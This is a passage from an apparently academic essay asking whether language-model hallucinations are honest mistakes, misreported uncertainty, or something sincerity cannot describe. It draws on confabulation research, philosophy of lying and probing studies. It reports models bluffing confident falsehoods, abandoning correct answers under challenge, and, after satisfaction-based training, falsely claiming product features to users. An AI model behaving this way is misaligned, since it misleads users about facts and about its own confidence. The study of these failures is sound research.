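These studies report differences averaged over many trials and people, so they don't show that anyone could tell from brain activity whether a single memory is true. They also concern minor mistakes by healthy people, not the elaborate stories of patients like HW. Neither limit weakens the argument much, because it requires only one kind of sincere speaker whose brain activity differs between true and false memories in a way the speaker can't report.

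This argument doesn't show that models are sincere, though. It works for people because they seem to have no conscious access to the difference in brain activity. If a participant had felt that a shape was only vaguely familiar but said "I definitely saw that one" anyway, the imaging results wouldn't make that statement sincere. Applying the argument to a model requires finding out whether its internal signal can affect what it says.

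### Whether the comparison fits language models

Several researchers prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination" for models. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, recommend it partly because a hallucination is a false perception and a language model doesn't perceive anything. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, compared true and hallucinated outputs in existing test sets and found that the hallucinated ones were more story-like and coherent. They liken this to the human habit of making sense of things through narrative.

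In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use the word more narrowly, for confident errors that persist however the question is phrased. They think models and brains produce falsehoods through fundamentally different mechanisms but in analogous patterns. They also cite a survey in which about 40% of researchers preferred a third term, "fabrication", which sounds more deliberate.

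Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) reject the comparison in *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They object that "confabulation" suggests something unusual happens when a model produces a falsehood, although it produces true sentences by the same process. This is a fair complaint about a term borrowed from the study of brain damage. But Moscovitch thinks that normal remembering also involves reconstruction, and that confabulating patients show an exaggerated version of distortions everyone produces. If he's right, true and false memories also share many of the same processes, and the objection is much weaker.

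A more serious difficulty comes from a test of whether patients confabulate to fill gaps in their memory. Schnider and his co-authors asked 15 questions about people, places and things that don't exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" Nobody could remember her, so any answer had to be invented. Healthy participants answered an average of 0.8 of these questions, spontaneous confabulators 3.2 and the other amnesic patients 1.1. The differences weren't statistically significant, and nine of the 15 patients who took the test answered none of the questions.

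This is very close to asking a model about Brenda Johnston when it has learned nothing about her. Unlike the model in that example, most of these patients didn't invent a biography for every unfamiliar name, despite their severe amnesia. They confabulated mainly from real memories.

The result is limited evidence, because only five spontaneous confabulators took the test and their average was four times that of the healthy group. Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012), in *Forms of confabulation*, later studied 29 amnesic patients and found that gap-filling was linked only to what they call momentary confabulations, which patients give in answer to questions. In patients who acted on their stories, confabulation was instead associated with failing tests of reality filtering.

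Another common objection is that patients cling to their stories, while a chatbot will often apologise and change its answer as soon as someone questions it. Laban and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Are You Sure?* by giving ten language models classification tasks and then challenging their answers with phrases such as "Are you sure?" The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 17%. These models are now old, but the fall in accuracy shows that they gave up some right answers. A model that does this under mild pressure may just be going along with the user rather than revealing a doubt it had all along.

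The contrast with patients is also less sharp than it looks. Moscovitch reports that a confabulating patient confronted with the truth either sticks to the story or readily drops it "in deference to the examiner". He is struck by how little the patient seems to care either way. Patients are stubborn mostly when they are trying to act on the story.

A chatbot that only answers questions has few chances to act on what it says, but a coding agent has more. If the agent invents the name of a function and then writes a program that calls it, it has in some sense acted on its invention. This would be only weak evidence of belief, because a person can also act on a guess when there is nothing to lose by trying it. The evidence would be stronger if the agent relied on the invented function when a mistake would have serious consequences and it could have checked quickly.

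Secondary confabulation has a closer parallel. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found that models would commit to a wrong answer and then support it with further false claims, much as HW backed up his claim of a four-month marriage with a story about an adoption. When asked about those supporting claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models could often recognize a false claim, but only when it came up on its own. This looks quite like Moscovitch's failed check, in which a person doesn't use knowledge that should have ruled out an answer.

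Chatbots usually invent things in response to questions, so the closest human counterpart is probably provoked confabulation. In the 1996 study, patients who produced more false words in the memory test also tended to recall more of the real ones after a delay (a correlation of 0.76). Schnider and his co-authors suggest that these patients search a poor memory widely, which recovers more right answers but also more wrong ones. Similarly, a model that answers every question gives more right answers and more wrong ones than it would if it declined to answer when unsure.

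The evidence of sincerity is also weakest in provoked confabulation, which is a problem for the honest-mistake view. One 53-year-old woman in the study made up a story to explain why the hospital had to be in a different city. When asked about her plans for the day, she invented unrealistic activities but never tried to carry any of them out, and the researchers couldn't tell from her behaviour whether she believed what she said. An older name for such answers is "confabulations out of embarrassment", which implies that the patient senses the gap in memory and covers it up, perhaps without realising. Such a patient is more like a student bluffing in an exam than like HW.

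## The view that hallucinations misreport uncertainty

On the misreporting view, a hallucinating model acts much like a student who bluffs in an exam by writing down an answer they think is probably wrong. Scott Alexander develops this comparison in his Astral Codex Ten blog post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026).

At school, Alexander guessed on multiple-choice questions but never on short-answer ones. He could have written "John Smith" whenever a question asked for a name. He estimates that one person in 10,000 has that name, so this might have earned him about one extra point in all his years of school. A student could also invent an entire essay. In Alexander's example, the student writes that Thomas Edison invented the cotton gin in 1910 and cites a book on the subject by the historian John Smith. Hardly anyone does this, because a one-in-a-million chance of a better grade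 isn't worth the embarrassment. Models have no shame to stop them from guessing, and Alexander thinks their training rewards the rare lucky guess without punishing the wrong ones.

Alexander originally called the piece "Lies, Not Hallucinations", and he still likes that framing, partly because, as he understands it, features related to deception are active in a model while it hallucinates. Friends talked him out of the word "lies". A liar normally has a true answer and replaces it with a false one, whereas the model has no better answer than "John Smith". Alexander concludes that the model gives its real best guess while knowing that the guess is very unlikely to be right.

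This may concede too much. Someone can believe an answer is false without knowing the right one. A student who thinks "John Smith" has one chance in 10,000 of being right is almost certain that it was someone else. If a friend sincerely wanted to know and the student replied "It was John Smith", most people would call that a lie, even though the student had no better name to give. The same answer seems milder on an exam because of the setting.

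The comparison also works only if the model has some doubt to leave out. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) assumes that when a widely used model gets a general knowledge question wrong, it has more likely made something up than learned a false belief. The paper makes this assumption for simplicity and doesn't test it directly. It also makes an exception for questions that play on popular misconceptions, where a model could easily have picked up the error from its training text.

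One experiment gives this view some support. Researchers asked a version of Llama 2 thousands of trivia questions, ten times each. They then trained it to say it couldn't answer the questions it had never got right, and to introduce its other answers with words that reflected how often it had been right. They tested it on 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, whose answers it had no way of knowing. Before the training, it declined none of these questions. Afterwards, it declined about 80% of them, but fewer than 4% of another 1,000 questions that it could almost certainly answer.

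So training on trivia taught the model to treat two different sets of questions differently, which would be hard if it had no internal way to tell them apart. But it might have relied on a crude clue, such as how obscure questions about research papers look. The result also doesn't show that the model registered any doubt about its wrong answers before the training.

### Matching the model instead of the world

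Yona and colleagues argue that developers should aim for faithful uncertainty partly because it is easier to achieve than truth. To avoid all false statements, a model would have to separate its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly, and they doubt that models can. In the studies they review, AUROC, which measures this separation, is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that got 25% of questions wrong. To cut its errors to 5% by declining to answer, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%.

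A model that can express doubt doesn't have to choose between stating falsehoods and withholding truths. Suppose it has a confidence of 0.6 in each of 100 answers, and 60 are right. If it could only assert or decline, it would have to state 40 falsehoods or withhold 60 truths. By hedging, it can give all 100 answers and indicate how far to trust them.

To do this, the model needs only to detect that its confidence is 0.6 and choose words that convey about 0.6. It doesn't need to know whether the answer is true. Yona and her co-authors call this a "closed-loop problem", because both the confidence and the words come from the model. They measure the two as follows:

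confidence in a claim = 1 − the share of repeated answers that contradict it

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|, averaged over the claims in the response

Decisiveness here is the probability that a reader would give the claim based only on the wording. Neither formula mentions the correct answer.

The argument shows that the goal doesn't depend on solving the problem of truth, but it doesn't show that a model can reach the goal. An experimenter measures a model's confidence by asking the same question many times and counting contradictions. A model writing one answer hasn't done that, so it needs an internal signal that carries the same information and can affect its wording. Yona and her co-authors think there is good evidence of such signals, but they warn that a model might learn to imitate doubt, for example by hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. Also, if a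 fixed set of training examples teaches a model to say "I don't know" about something it does know, it teaches the model to overstate its uncertainty.

Readers may also take faithful wording to mean more than it does. Under this definition, "I'm confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer again, so the phrase can be faithful even when the model repeats a popular myth every time. Yona and her co-authors count such errors as honest mistakes, so their version of the misreporting view covers only hallucinations where the model's internal confidence was low. They believe many answers fit that description, since current models tend to use confident wording even when repeated sampling shows low confidence.

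### Degrees of insincerity

Philosophers of language also judge sincerity without checking the facts. Marsili writes in *Lying and Insincerity* that sincerity "is measured against the mind, not against the world". This standard is hard to apply to a speaker who is merely unsure.

It is unclear whether the traditional condition for lying, that the speaker believes the statement is false, is met here. Marsili objects to both of Thomas Carson's alternatives. The first requires the speaker to think the statement is probably false, which makes the boundary depend on an arbitrary meaning of "probably". If 75% confidence that a statement is false is enough for a lie, it is hard to see why 60% isn't. The second requires only that the speaker doesn't believe the statement is true. This is too loose, because it counts people as lying when they have no opinion on the matter and say whatever suits them.

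Under his own condition, first proposed in *Lying as a scalar phenomenon* (2014), a statement is insincere if the speaker thinks it more likely false than true. The direction of the gap between belief and wording matters as well as its size. Someone with a credence of 0.75 who says "certainly" seems more insincere than someone with the same credence who says "perhaps", because people generally regard understatement as prudent and overstatement as misleading.

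Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, bases his account of lying on the harm to the listener. People need accurate credences to get what they want, and a liar expects to make the listener's credence less accurate. Krauss calls this expected loss of accuracy "expected epistemic damage" and proposes that a statement is a lie only if the speaker expects it to do such damage to a listener who trusts it. The more confident the speaker is that the statement is false, the greater the expected damage and the blame.

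Krauss's test case is a speaker with a credence of 0.51 who makes an unqualified statement to someone with a credence of 0.5. The listener assumes the speaker is much surer than 0.51 and raises their own credence to 0.8. By Marsili's condition this isn't a lie, since the speaker thinks the statement is slightly more likely to be true than false. Krauss thinks the speaker is to blame in the same way liars are, because the statement left the listener worse off.

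Benton (2018), in *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence*, points out that this reasoning also counts some honest people as liars. Suppose two people both have a credence of 0.8 in a claim, and one makes the other slightly more confident by asserting it. By the speaker's own standards, the listener's credence is now less accurate, even though the speaker was trying to tell the truth. Krauss's condition also misses some obvious lies. If the listener is already certain of a falsehood, repeating it can't make their credence less accurate, but a speaker who knows it is false is still lying.

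### A speaker who is 30% sure

Suppose a listener asks a speaker when a bridge opened. The speaker has a credence of 0.3 that it opened in 1847 and a lower credence in any other year. The listener starts with a credence of 0.05 in 1847. Hearing "It was 1847" raises the listener's credence to 0.9, while "I think it was 1847" raises it only to 0.5.

Krauss doesn't commit himself to one measure of accuracy, but squared error is a common choice. If the listener's credence is *x*, the speaker expects its squared error to be

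0.3(1 − *x*)² + 0.7*x*² = 0.21 + (*x* − 0.3)²

The expected error is lowest when the listener's credence equals the speaker's, and it grows with the distance between them. At the start, the second term is (0.05 − 0.3)² = 0.0625. After the flat statement it rises to 0.36, so the expected damage is the increase of about 0.30. After "I think it was 1847" it is 0.04, lower than at the start, so the speaker expects the answer to have helped the listener.

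| Account | "It was 1847" | "I think it was 1847" |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional condition | Unclear whether 70% doubt amounts to believing it false | Equally unclear |
| Marsili | A lie, because 0.7 is greater than 0.3 | A milder lie, or no lie if the phrase marks a guess |
| Krauss | Meets the condition for a lie | Not a lie |
| Yona and colleagues | Faithfulness of 0.4 | Faithfulness of 0.8 |

In the last row, the speaker is a model that contradicts "1847" in seven of every ten repeated answers, and the listener's final credence measures decisiveness.

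Marsili's verdict on the hedged version depends on what "I think" conveys. If it means "more likely than not", a speaker who is 30% confident is still overstating their confidence. "Perhaps it was 1847" would be safer, because Marsili holds that "perhaps" can weaken a statement into a supposition, which can't be a lie. Mandelkern and Dorst would be more lenient about both versions, since 1847 is the speaker's best guess.

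The accounts also treat excessive caution differently. The faithfulness score penalises a model equally for understating its confidence and for overstating it by the same amount. Marsili holds that overstating it is usually worse.

### Whether a guess in an exam is insincere

One reply is that people don't call a student dishonest for guessing on an exam. Marsili himself lists guesses and bets among the things people can say without risk of lying. Kalai and colleagues describe language models as always in "test-taking" mode, because developers mostly evaluate them with exams that penalise expressions of uncertainty. If so, perhaps a model's unhedged answers are also guesses, and no more dishonest than the student's.

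But an examiner already knows the answer. If a student writes that the bridge opened in 1847 when it opened in 1852, the examiner gives 1847 no credence before or after reading it, so by Krauss's measure the answer does no damage. At worst, the student gives a false impression of how much they studied. A chatbot user usually asks because they don't know the answer, and may well believe the one they get.

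Even in exams, some guesses seem worse than others. A student who ticks a box gives no reason for the choice, and everyone understands that it may be random. Alexander's invented essay is different because it cites a historian, which implies that the writer has read one. Kalai and his co-authors note that bluffs are often very specific, such as "September 30" when the student could have written "Sometime in autumn". The vaguer answer is more likely to be true and conveys less false confidence, but it might earn no marks.

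The exam defence might still excuse the model, even though the user is misled. If a model's training has in effect treated every question as a test, its answers may be guesses made under the only rules it has learned. Kalai and his co-authors observe that people learn outside school that admitting uncertainty is often useful, while models are still given exams. The problem between the model and the user then looks more like a misunderstanding about the rules than an attempt to deceive.

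### Mismatch and wrongdoing

Critics can also object that misreporting without any intention to mislead is a defect, not a form of dishonesty. The objection is partly right, because "misreport" can mean either that the words convey more confidence than the speaker has or that the speaker has done something wrong by using them. Misreported uncertainty, as defined here, requires only the first.

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) shows how common such mismatches could be even in a well-calibrated model. A model might have 70% confidence in each of 50 trivia answers, get 35 right, and state all 50 without hedging. None of these answers is a lie by Marsili's condition, because the model is more confident that each answer is true than that it is false. But all 50, including the 35 correct ones, convey too much confidence, and a user who believes them all will be wrong 15 times. DeVilling calls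 the communication deceptive but denies that the model intends to deceive.

Calling the mismatch a wrong requires further argument. In *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, Marsili separates two reasons for blaming liars. They break a norm of sincerity, and they usually try to give people inaccurate credences. The second reason clearly involves an intention, but the first may not, and Marsili reports growing agreement among philosophers that people can lie without intending to deceive. So the model could still be insincere without such an intention, although it wouldn't be lying under the MASK benchmark's definition.

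Bluffing can also be a fault even if the model isn't to blame. Evans and his co-authors propose a standard against negligent falsehoods that applies whether or not a system meant to mislead anyone. *Model Integrity and Character* quotes Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets a similar standard by listing calibrated uncertainty as one component of honesty. A model that bluffs falls short of that standard whatever its intentions, and the responsibility may lie with the people who trained it.

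Marsili's later wording of his condition adds that the speaker must *take herself* to be more confident that the statement is false than that it is true, so doubt she is unaware of doesn't count. Repeated sampling can show that a model would contradict "1847" seven times in ten, which is enough to establish a mismatch. To call the model insincere in Marsili's sense, we would also have to show that it registers its own doubt when it answers.

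## The view that sincerity does not apply to language models

The honest-mistake and misreporting views disagree about the model's attitude to "Portland", but both assume it has one. People reject this assumption for different reasons. Some think a language model has no concern for truth, some think it has no beliefs, and others think the speaker in the chat window is a character the model plays. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

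### Indifference to truth

In his essay *On Bullshit*, first published in 1986, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that some speech is neither honest nor a lie. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, but a bullshitter, such as a student who hasn't done the reading but wants to sound well informed, doesn't care whether a statement is true. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes a passage in which Frankfurt says that bullshit misrepresents the speaker's "enterprise", or what the speaker is up to, and doesn't have to be false. So "Honolulu" could be bullshit as easily as "Portland".

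Hicks, Humphries and Slater apply this account to ChatGPT. They call speech that is indifferent to truth soft bullshit if the speaker isn't trying to mislead anyone about their agenda, and hard bullshit if the speaker is trying to. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it has some, they come from its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing text. They are less sure that it produces hard bullshit, a claim that requires treating its function of imitating human speech as something like an intention to pass for an ordinary speaker. In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge (2025) replies that their critique has implausible implications, and draws on several rival philosophical accounts of what a function is.

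The first case proves very little, because a thermometer has no intention to convey truths either, yet its reading depends closely on the temperature. Calling a system indifferent to truth can mean that it doesn't care about truth or that its output doesn't depend on what is true. Only the second kind of indifference would make the output unreliable, and researchers can test for it.

A model that answers differently about familiar and unfamiliar subjects isn't completely indifferent in that second sense. It names Honolulu as Obama's birthplace nearly every time because he was born there and its training text recorded the fact. Some models also contain circuits that distinguish known names from unknown ones. But if the model states both birthplaces without hedging, its tone doesn't depend on whether it has good information. It may be indifferent in its wording but not in its choice of city,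 much as a student can answer half an exam from knowledge and bluff the rest in the same style.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measure indifference by comparing what a model claims with the probability it gives to the claim in a separate multiple-choice question. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where *p* is that probability, *y* is 1 if the model claims the statement is true and 0 if it claims the statement is false, and *r* is the correlation between them across many statements. An index near 1 means that the claims have almost nothing to do with the probabilities. An index near 0 means that they follow the probabilities closely, either directly, which Liang and colleagues treat as sincerity, or in reverse, which they treat as systematic lying. They therefore separate "honest-mistake" hallucinations, which follow an inaccurate internal belief, from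 bullshit hallucinations, which ignore it.

Liang and colleagues tested shopping assistants built on two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. A user wanted a product with a particular feature, and the assistant had information that the cheapest product had the feature, information that it didn't, or no information either way. With no information, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature 20.9% of the time. After training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction, it did so 84.5% of the time. When its information showed that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The Bullshit Index rose by about 0.29. The researchers think the training mainly made the model less committed to reporting what it registered, rather than confusing it about the products.

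These are old models, and the researchers chose a reward that favoured pleasing the user. But the same model was much less indifferent before this training than after it, which is hard to reconcile with the view that indifference follows from what a language model is. DeVilling attributes the indifference to the reward, and holds that there can be "bullshit without bullshitter" whenever training rewards a system for sounding convincing regardless of accuracy. By that reasoning, a reward that penalised confident errors would make a system less of a bullshitter, even if it still had no feelings about truth.

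A model can have a low index and still misreport its uncertainty. Suppose it gives half of a set of statements a probability of 0.55 and flatly calls them true, and gives the other half 0.45 and flatly calls them false. Its index is 0 because its claims follow its probabilities perfectly, but every claim sounds far more certain than those probabilities warrant. Bullshit can also involve misreporting. A student who bluffs may know that they are guessing, and may be a bullshitter because they know it. The indifference argument therefore gives a reason to doubt that models lie, but little reason to think that they have no uncertainty to report.

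### Absence of belief

The argument that models lack beliefs is more sweeping, because if a model has no beliefs or credences, it has no level of confidence that an unhedged answer of "Portland" could overstate.

People who deny that language models have beliefs usually argue that the models only predict sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but we track the truth in some areas because it helps us do that. A model might likewise track truth because that helps it predict text. They leave open whether it does, and propose four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like. They wrote the conditions for beliefs about the world in general, but each can be applied to the claim that a model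 is unsure whether Brenda Johnston was born in Portland.

Accuracy requires the state to match the facts on questions where we'd expect the model to have true beliefs. If an experimenter reads the state as a credence, it should be high for Honolulu and other well-documented birthplaces, and low for false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein also suggest including claims that nobody could reasonably believe or disbelieve, such as that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. If the model seemed certain about the stars, we'd have little reason to think it had doubts about Portland. Accuracy isn't enough, because other properties can coincide with truth in a test set. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein took probes that had scored over 80% on common facts and tested them on negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

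Coherence requires the state to roughly obey the rules of probability and to stay stable when the claim is reworded. If the model's credence that she was born in Portland, Oregon, is 0.09, its credence that she was born somewhere else should be about 0.91. Its credence that she was born in Oregon should be at least 0.09, since Portland is in Oregon. If its measured credence in Oregon were 0.02, it would be hard to say how unsure the model was. Humans break these rules too, so Herrmann and Levinstein ask only for enough coherence to make the description useful.

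Uniformity requires the same method of reading the state to work across subjects. A method that detected doubt about birthplaces but failed on drug doses would be little use for finding out what the model doubts in general. They report some weak evidence against uniformity, since the direction in a model's activations that marks truth seems to differ even between affirmative and negative sentences about cities. But this condition is partly about our convenience. A model that registered doubt differently for each subject would still have doubts, but we would have no single way to measure them.

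The last condition, use, matters most for sincerity. The model must use the state, in a way appropriate to belief, when it works out what to output. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. If experimenters alter its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false, and it then recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that belief. In the Brenda Johnston case, experimenters could strengthen the supposed doubt just before the model answers. The model might then hedge, decline to answer or look for more information. If its response didn't change, observers could read the signal but the model wouldn't be using it as doubt. Passing this test wouldn't show that the model was honest, because a bluffer also uses their doubt, for example to decide when to add convincing detail.

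All four conditions come in degrees, so a model's uncertainty might be somewhat like a belief. This weakens the argument that there is nothing to misreport because the uncertainty isn't quite a belief.

### Belief as a useful prediction

Another reply is that a system can have beliefs without any special internal state. Philosophers called interpretationists hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent with those beliefs and desires predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well such predictions work. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked three questions about how likely an unknown fact was and 13 that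 required decisions depending on that fact, including bets.

They then assumed that a single hidden number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, explained all 16 responses to a case. They estimated it from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked responses correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions stayed accurate even for types of decision and subject areas that the researchers had left out when fitting the method. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. Weaker models were much less predictable, and often acted only at a higher probability when the same choice was worded as a bet.

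Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that behaviour alone could reveal stable beliefs, partly because nobody can pay a model for a winning bet and it might not care about the money. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that behaviour is more informative, at least for capable models, though they accept that a sceptic could agree with every result and still deny that the models believe anything. Their cases also gave the model evidence to weigh, which is different from asking it to recall a birthplace it never learned.

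Still, the method suggests what it would mean for a model to be unsure about Portland. It would turn down an even bet on Portland, and it would check the city before posting a parcel to her birthplace. If it did both and still answered "Portland" flatly, the answer would not fit the rest of its behaviour, and "misreported uncertainty" would describe it well. If it accepted the bet and posted the parcel without checking, "sincere error" would fit better.

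### Role play

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) allow talk of belief but think people attribute the beliefs to the wrong thing. They argue that a chatbot plays a character, usually a helpful and knowledgeable assistant, and that this character can have beliefs within the role. On their view, the underlying system, which they call the simulator, has no beliefs or true voice of its own.

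They compare the model to an improvising actor because it doesn't settle on a character in advance. Suppose a user plays 20 questions with a chatbot and asks it to think of an object. The chatbot gives consistent answers, and at the end it names an object that fits them. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well. It never picked an object at the start, although a person would have.

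This gives Shanahan and colleagues a way to sort falsehoods into three kinds. The first is said in good faith. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup may state that France are the champions, and they describe it as playing a character who tells the truth as of 2018. A character can also deceive on purpose, as when someone prompts a model to play a dishonest car dealer. Third, the model can make things up, which they call a natural mode for a model without further training. They propose telling made-up answers from good-faith ones by repeating the question and seeing how much the answers vary.

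A novelist may be unsure what a doctor in her story will say next, but the doctor can still give a diagnosis with complete conviction. If the model's 0.09 is like the novelist's indecision, the character who flatly answers "Portland" hasn't misreported any uncertainty. But a knowledgeable, honest assistant who had never heard of Brenda Johnston would say so, as Shanahan and colleagues accept when they discuss the World Cup. So either the model is playing that part badly, or it has drifted into playing someone who bluffs.

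Some evidence suggests that a model's internal states can stay separate from the role it plays. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, and used probes to test whether the model internally represented the figures' outdated beliefs as true. Prompting changed the model's answers but had little effect on the probe readings. Training on examples of the character's answers moved the readings by only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. When challenged, the model maintained the outdated claims only 14% of the time. A more thorough method, which also trained the model on the character's descriptions of itself, moved the readings by 0.12, and the model then maintained the claims 62% of the time.

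This supports the distinction between a model and its character, but it fits less well with the idea that there is nothing behind the role, because something in the model still separated modern truths from outdated ones while it spoke as Darwin. The probes may have detected how plausible a statement was rather than what the model believed, and nobody tested for doubt about an answer. The more deeply a role is trained, the less it seems to be only a performance. The assistant is the role that developers train most heavily, so its beliefs may be the hardest to separate from the network's. Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about models without such training, and they warn that their distinction may start to break down in models that have it.

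A model's degree of belief can also vary between conversations. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each round of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities came from differences in the reasoning the model had written. Two conversations with the same model can therefore amount to two speakers with somewhat different degrees of belief. For someone reading a single answer, the relevant uncertainty is probably whatever the network registered while producing it in that conversation, since only that could have changed the wording.

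### What remains without a sincere speaker

If all three arguments succeed, the model doesn't care about truth, has no beliefs and isn't the one speaking, so it makes no sense to blame it for bluffing. But a thermometer with a good sensor and a faulty display has no beliefs either, and an engineer can still find that the display disagrees with the sensor.

The same comparison works for a model. If readers take a flat answer to convey 0.9 confidence, and the model names Portland in 9% of its answers and Honolulu in 95%, Yona and her co-authors' faithfulness score is 0.19 for "Portland" and 0.95 for "Honolulu". Neither calculation depends on whether anyone meant what the sentence said.

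The effect on the reader doesn't depend on sincerity either. In the shopping study, people made worse purchases when the assistant made claims it had no evidence for, both before and after the extra training. Shanahan and colleagues similarly argue that a user tricked by a chatbot into sending money to a real bank account would take little comfort in learning that the chatbot was only playing a role.

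## What probes detect when a model makes something up

A model can misreport its uncertainty only if something inside it differs when it makes up an answer. Probes do find such a difference, but it is much less clear what the difference is. A probe might be detecting that the answer is false, that the model is unsure of it, or that the model has no stored information behind it. Each possibility would support a different conclusion about the model's sincerity.

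### How researchers build a probe

A probe that predicts errors learns from a model's activations and from marks showing which of its answers were wrong. Researchers have to choose where to take the activations, such as the last token of the answer. In one layer of a typical small model, these are a list of several thousand numbers, *h*, which the simplest kind of probe turns into a score between 0 and 1:

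score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until wrong answers tend to get high scores and right answers low ones. Researchers then usually report the probe's AUROC on questions left out of training.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, warn against treating the score as the model's degree of belief, even though it looks like a probability. A score of 0.5 might mean that the model is uncertain, or only that the probe found nothing useful in those activations. The probe also learns whatever best predicts the researchers' marks. If most of the wrong answers are about obscure people, a probe that detects obscurity will predict those marks well.

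An early example is *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), in which Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from a model's activations. The title goes further than the method, because they trained the network on statements that the model read, and a model isn't lying when it reads a false statement.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested this method and one by Burns and colleagues, and found that both "fail to generalize in very basic ways". The clearest failure was on negated sentences, where the output of a probe that detected truth should have flipped. Perhaps the probes had learned something like how familiar the pairing of "Paris" and "the capital of France" is, which adding "not" doesn't change.

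Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler replied in *Truth is Universal* (2024) with a classifier that accounts for whether a sentence is affirmative or negative. It separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy, so the trouble with negation was at least partly fixable. But Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad later gave it a harder test on 16 models, which included statements about things that don't exist, and it transferred poorly between subjects such as cities and medicines.

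### Where in an answer the signal appears

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied answers that models wrote themselves. They tested four small models on ten sets of questions and let the models reply in ordinary sentences, such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city…". They probed every layer and every token from the end of the question onwards, whereas earlier studies had mostly probed the last token of the question or the answer.

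The probe's signal was strong immediately after the question, before the model had written anything. It weakened as the answer began, peaked at the words that gave the answer ("Hartford"), and rose again more weakly towards the end. On trivia questions, moving the probe from the last token to the exact answer raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 for Mistral-7b-instruct. The best score from the model's output probabilities was 0.75. For Llama-3-8b-instruct, the probe's advantage over output probabilities was smaller, 0.83 against 0.79.

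The early signal is probably more about the question than the answer. If someone asks about Brenda Johnston, the model's activations may already differ from those for Obama when it finishes reading her name, early enough to affect how its reply begins. A signal that appears only at "Portland" comes after the model has written "She was born in", but still in time for it to add "but I'm not certain". Testing whether such signals do affect the wording requires a different kind of experiment, in which researchers alter the activations.

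Orgad and her co-authors then tested each probe on the other nine sets of questions. Most did better than chance, but usually only about as well as the model's output probabilities, which require no training, so the result is not strong evidence of a general signal for truth. Probes transferred best between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two tests of common sense. The researchers conclude that a model has several "skill-specific" ways of representing truth, and that when probes worked on very different tasks, they were probably using information already visible in its output probabilities.

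Another of their experiments helps show what the probes were detecting. They asked each trivia question 30 times and sorted the questions by the pattern of replies. They then trained probes to recognise each pattern from the activations behind a single answer. The probes were good at identifying questions to which a model gave more than ten different answers, with AUROCs from 0.84 to 0.90. They were much worse at identifying questions to which it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time (0.59 to 0.67). So the activations indicated fairly clearly whether a model's answers would vary, but only weakly whether it would keep repeating the same mistake.

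### Obama, Chicago and false associations

Cheang and colleagues explain why some errors are hard to detect. Suppose a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". On their account, the early layers gather stored information about Obama. Attention in the middle layers then carries it to the last word of the prompt, and the later layers select a word that fits the sentence. "Chicago" fits because the training text often mentions it alongside Obama.

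If the prompt had been "Barack Obama began his political career in the city of", much the same steps would have produced the same word, and it would have been right. (The paper's example of a true completion says Obama studied in Chicago, but he actually taught law there, so the association seems strong enough to mislead people too.) For Brenda Johnston, the early layers gather little information about her, so the model relies mostly on the rest of the prompt and names a plausible city.

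These examples are illustrations. The experiment itself used 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates, and gave them to two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. LLaMA got 3,506 right and 8,787 wrong. To sort the wrong answers, Cheang and colleagues stopped attention from carrying information out of the person's name and measured how much the output distribution changed. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the distribution before blocking, *P*, with the distribution after it, *Q*:

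JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M is the average of P and Q

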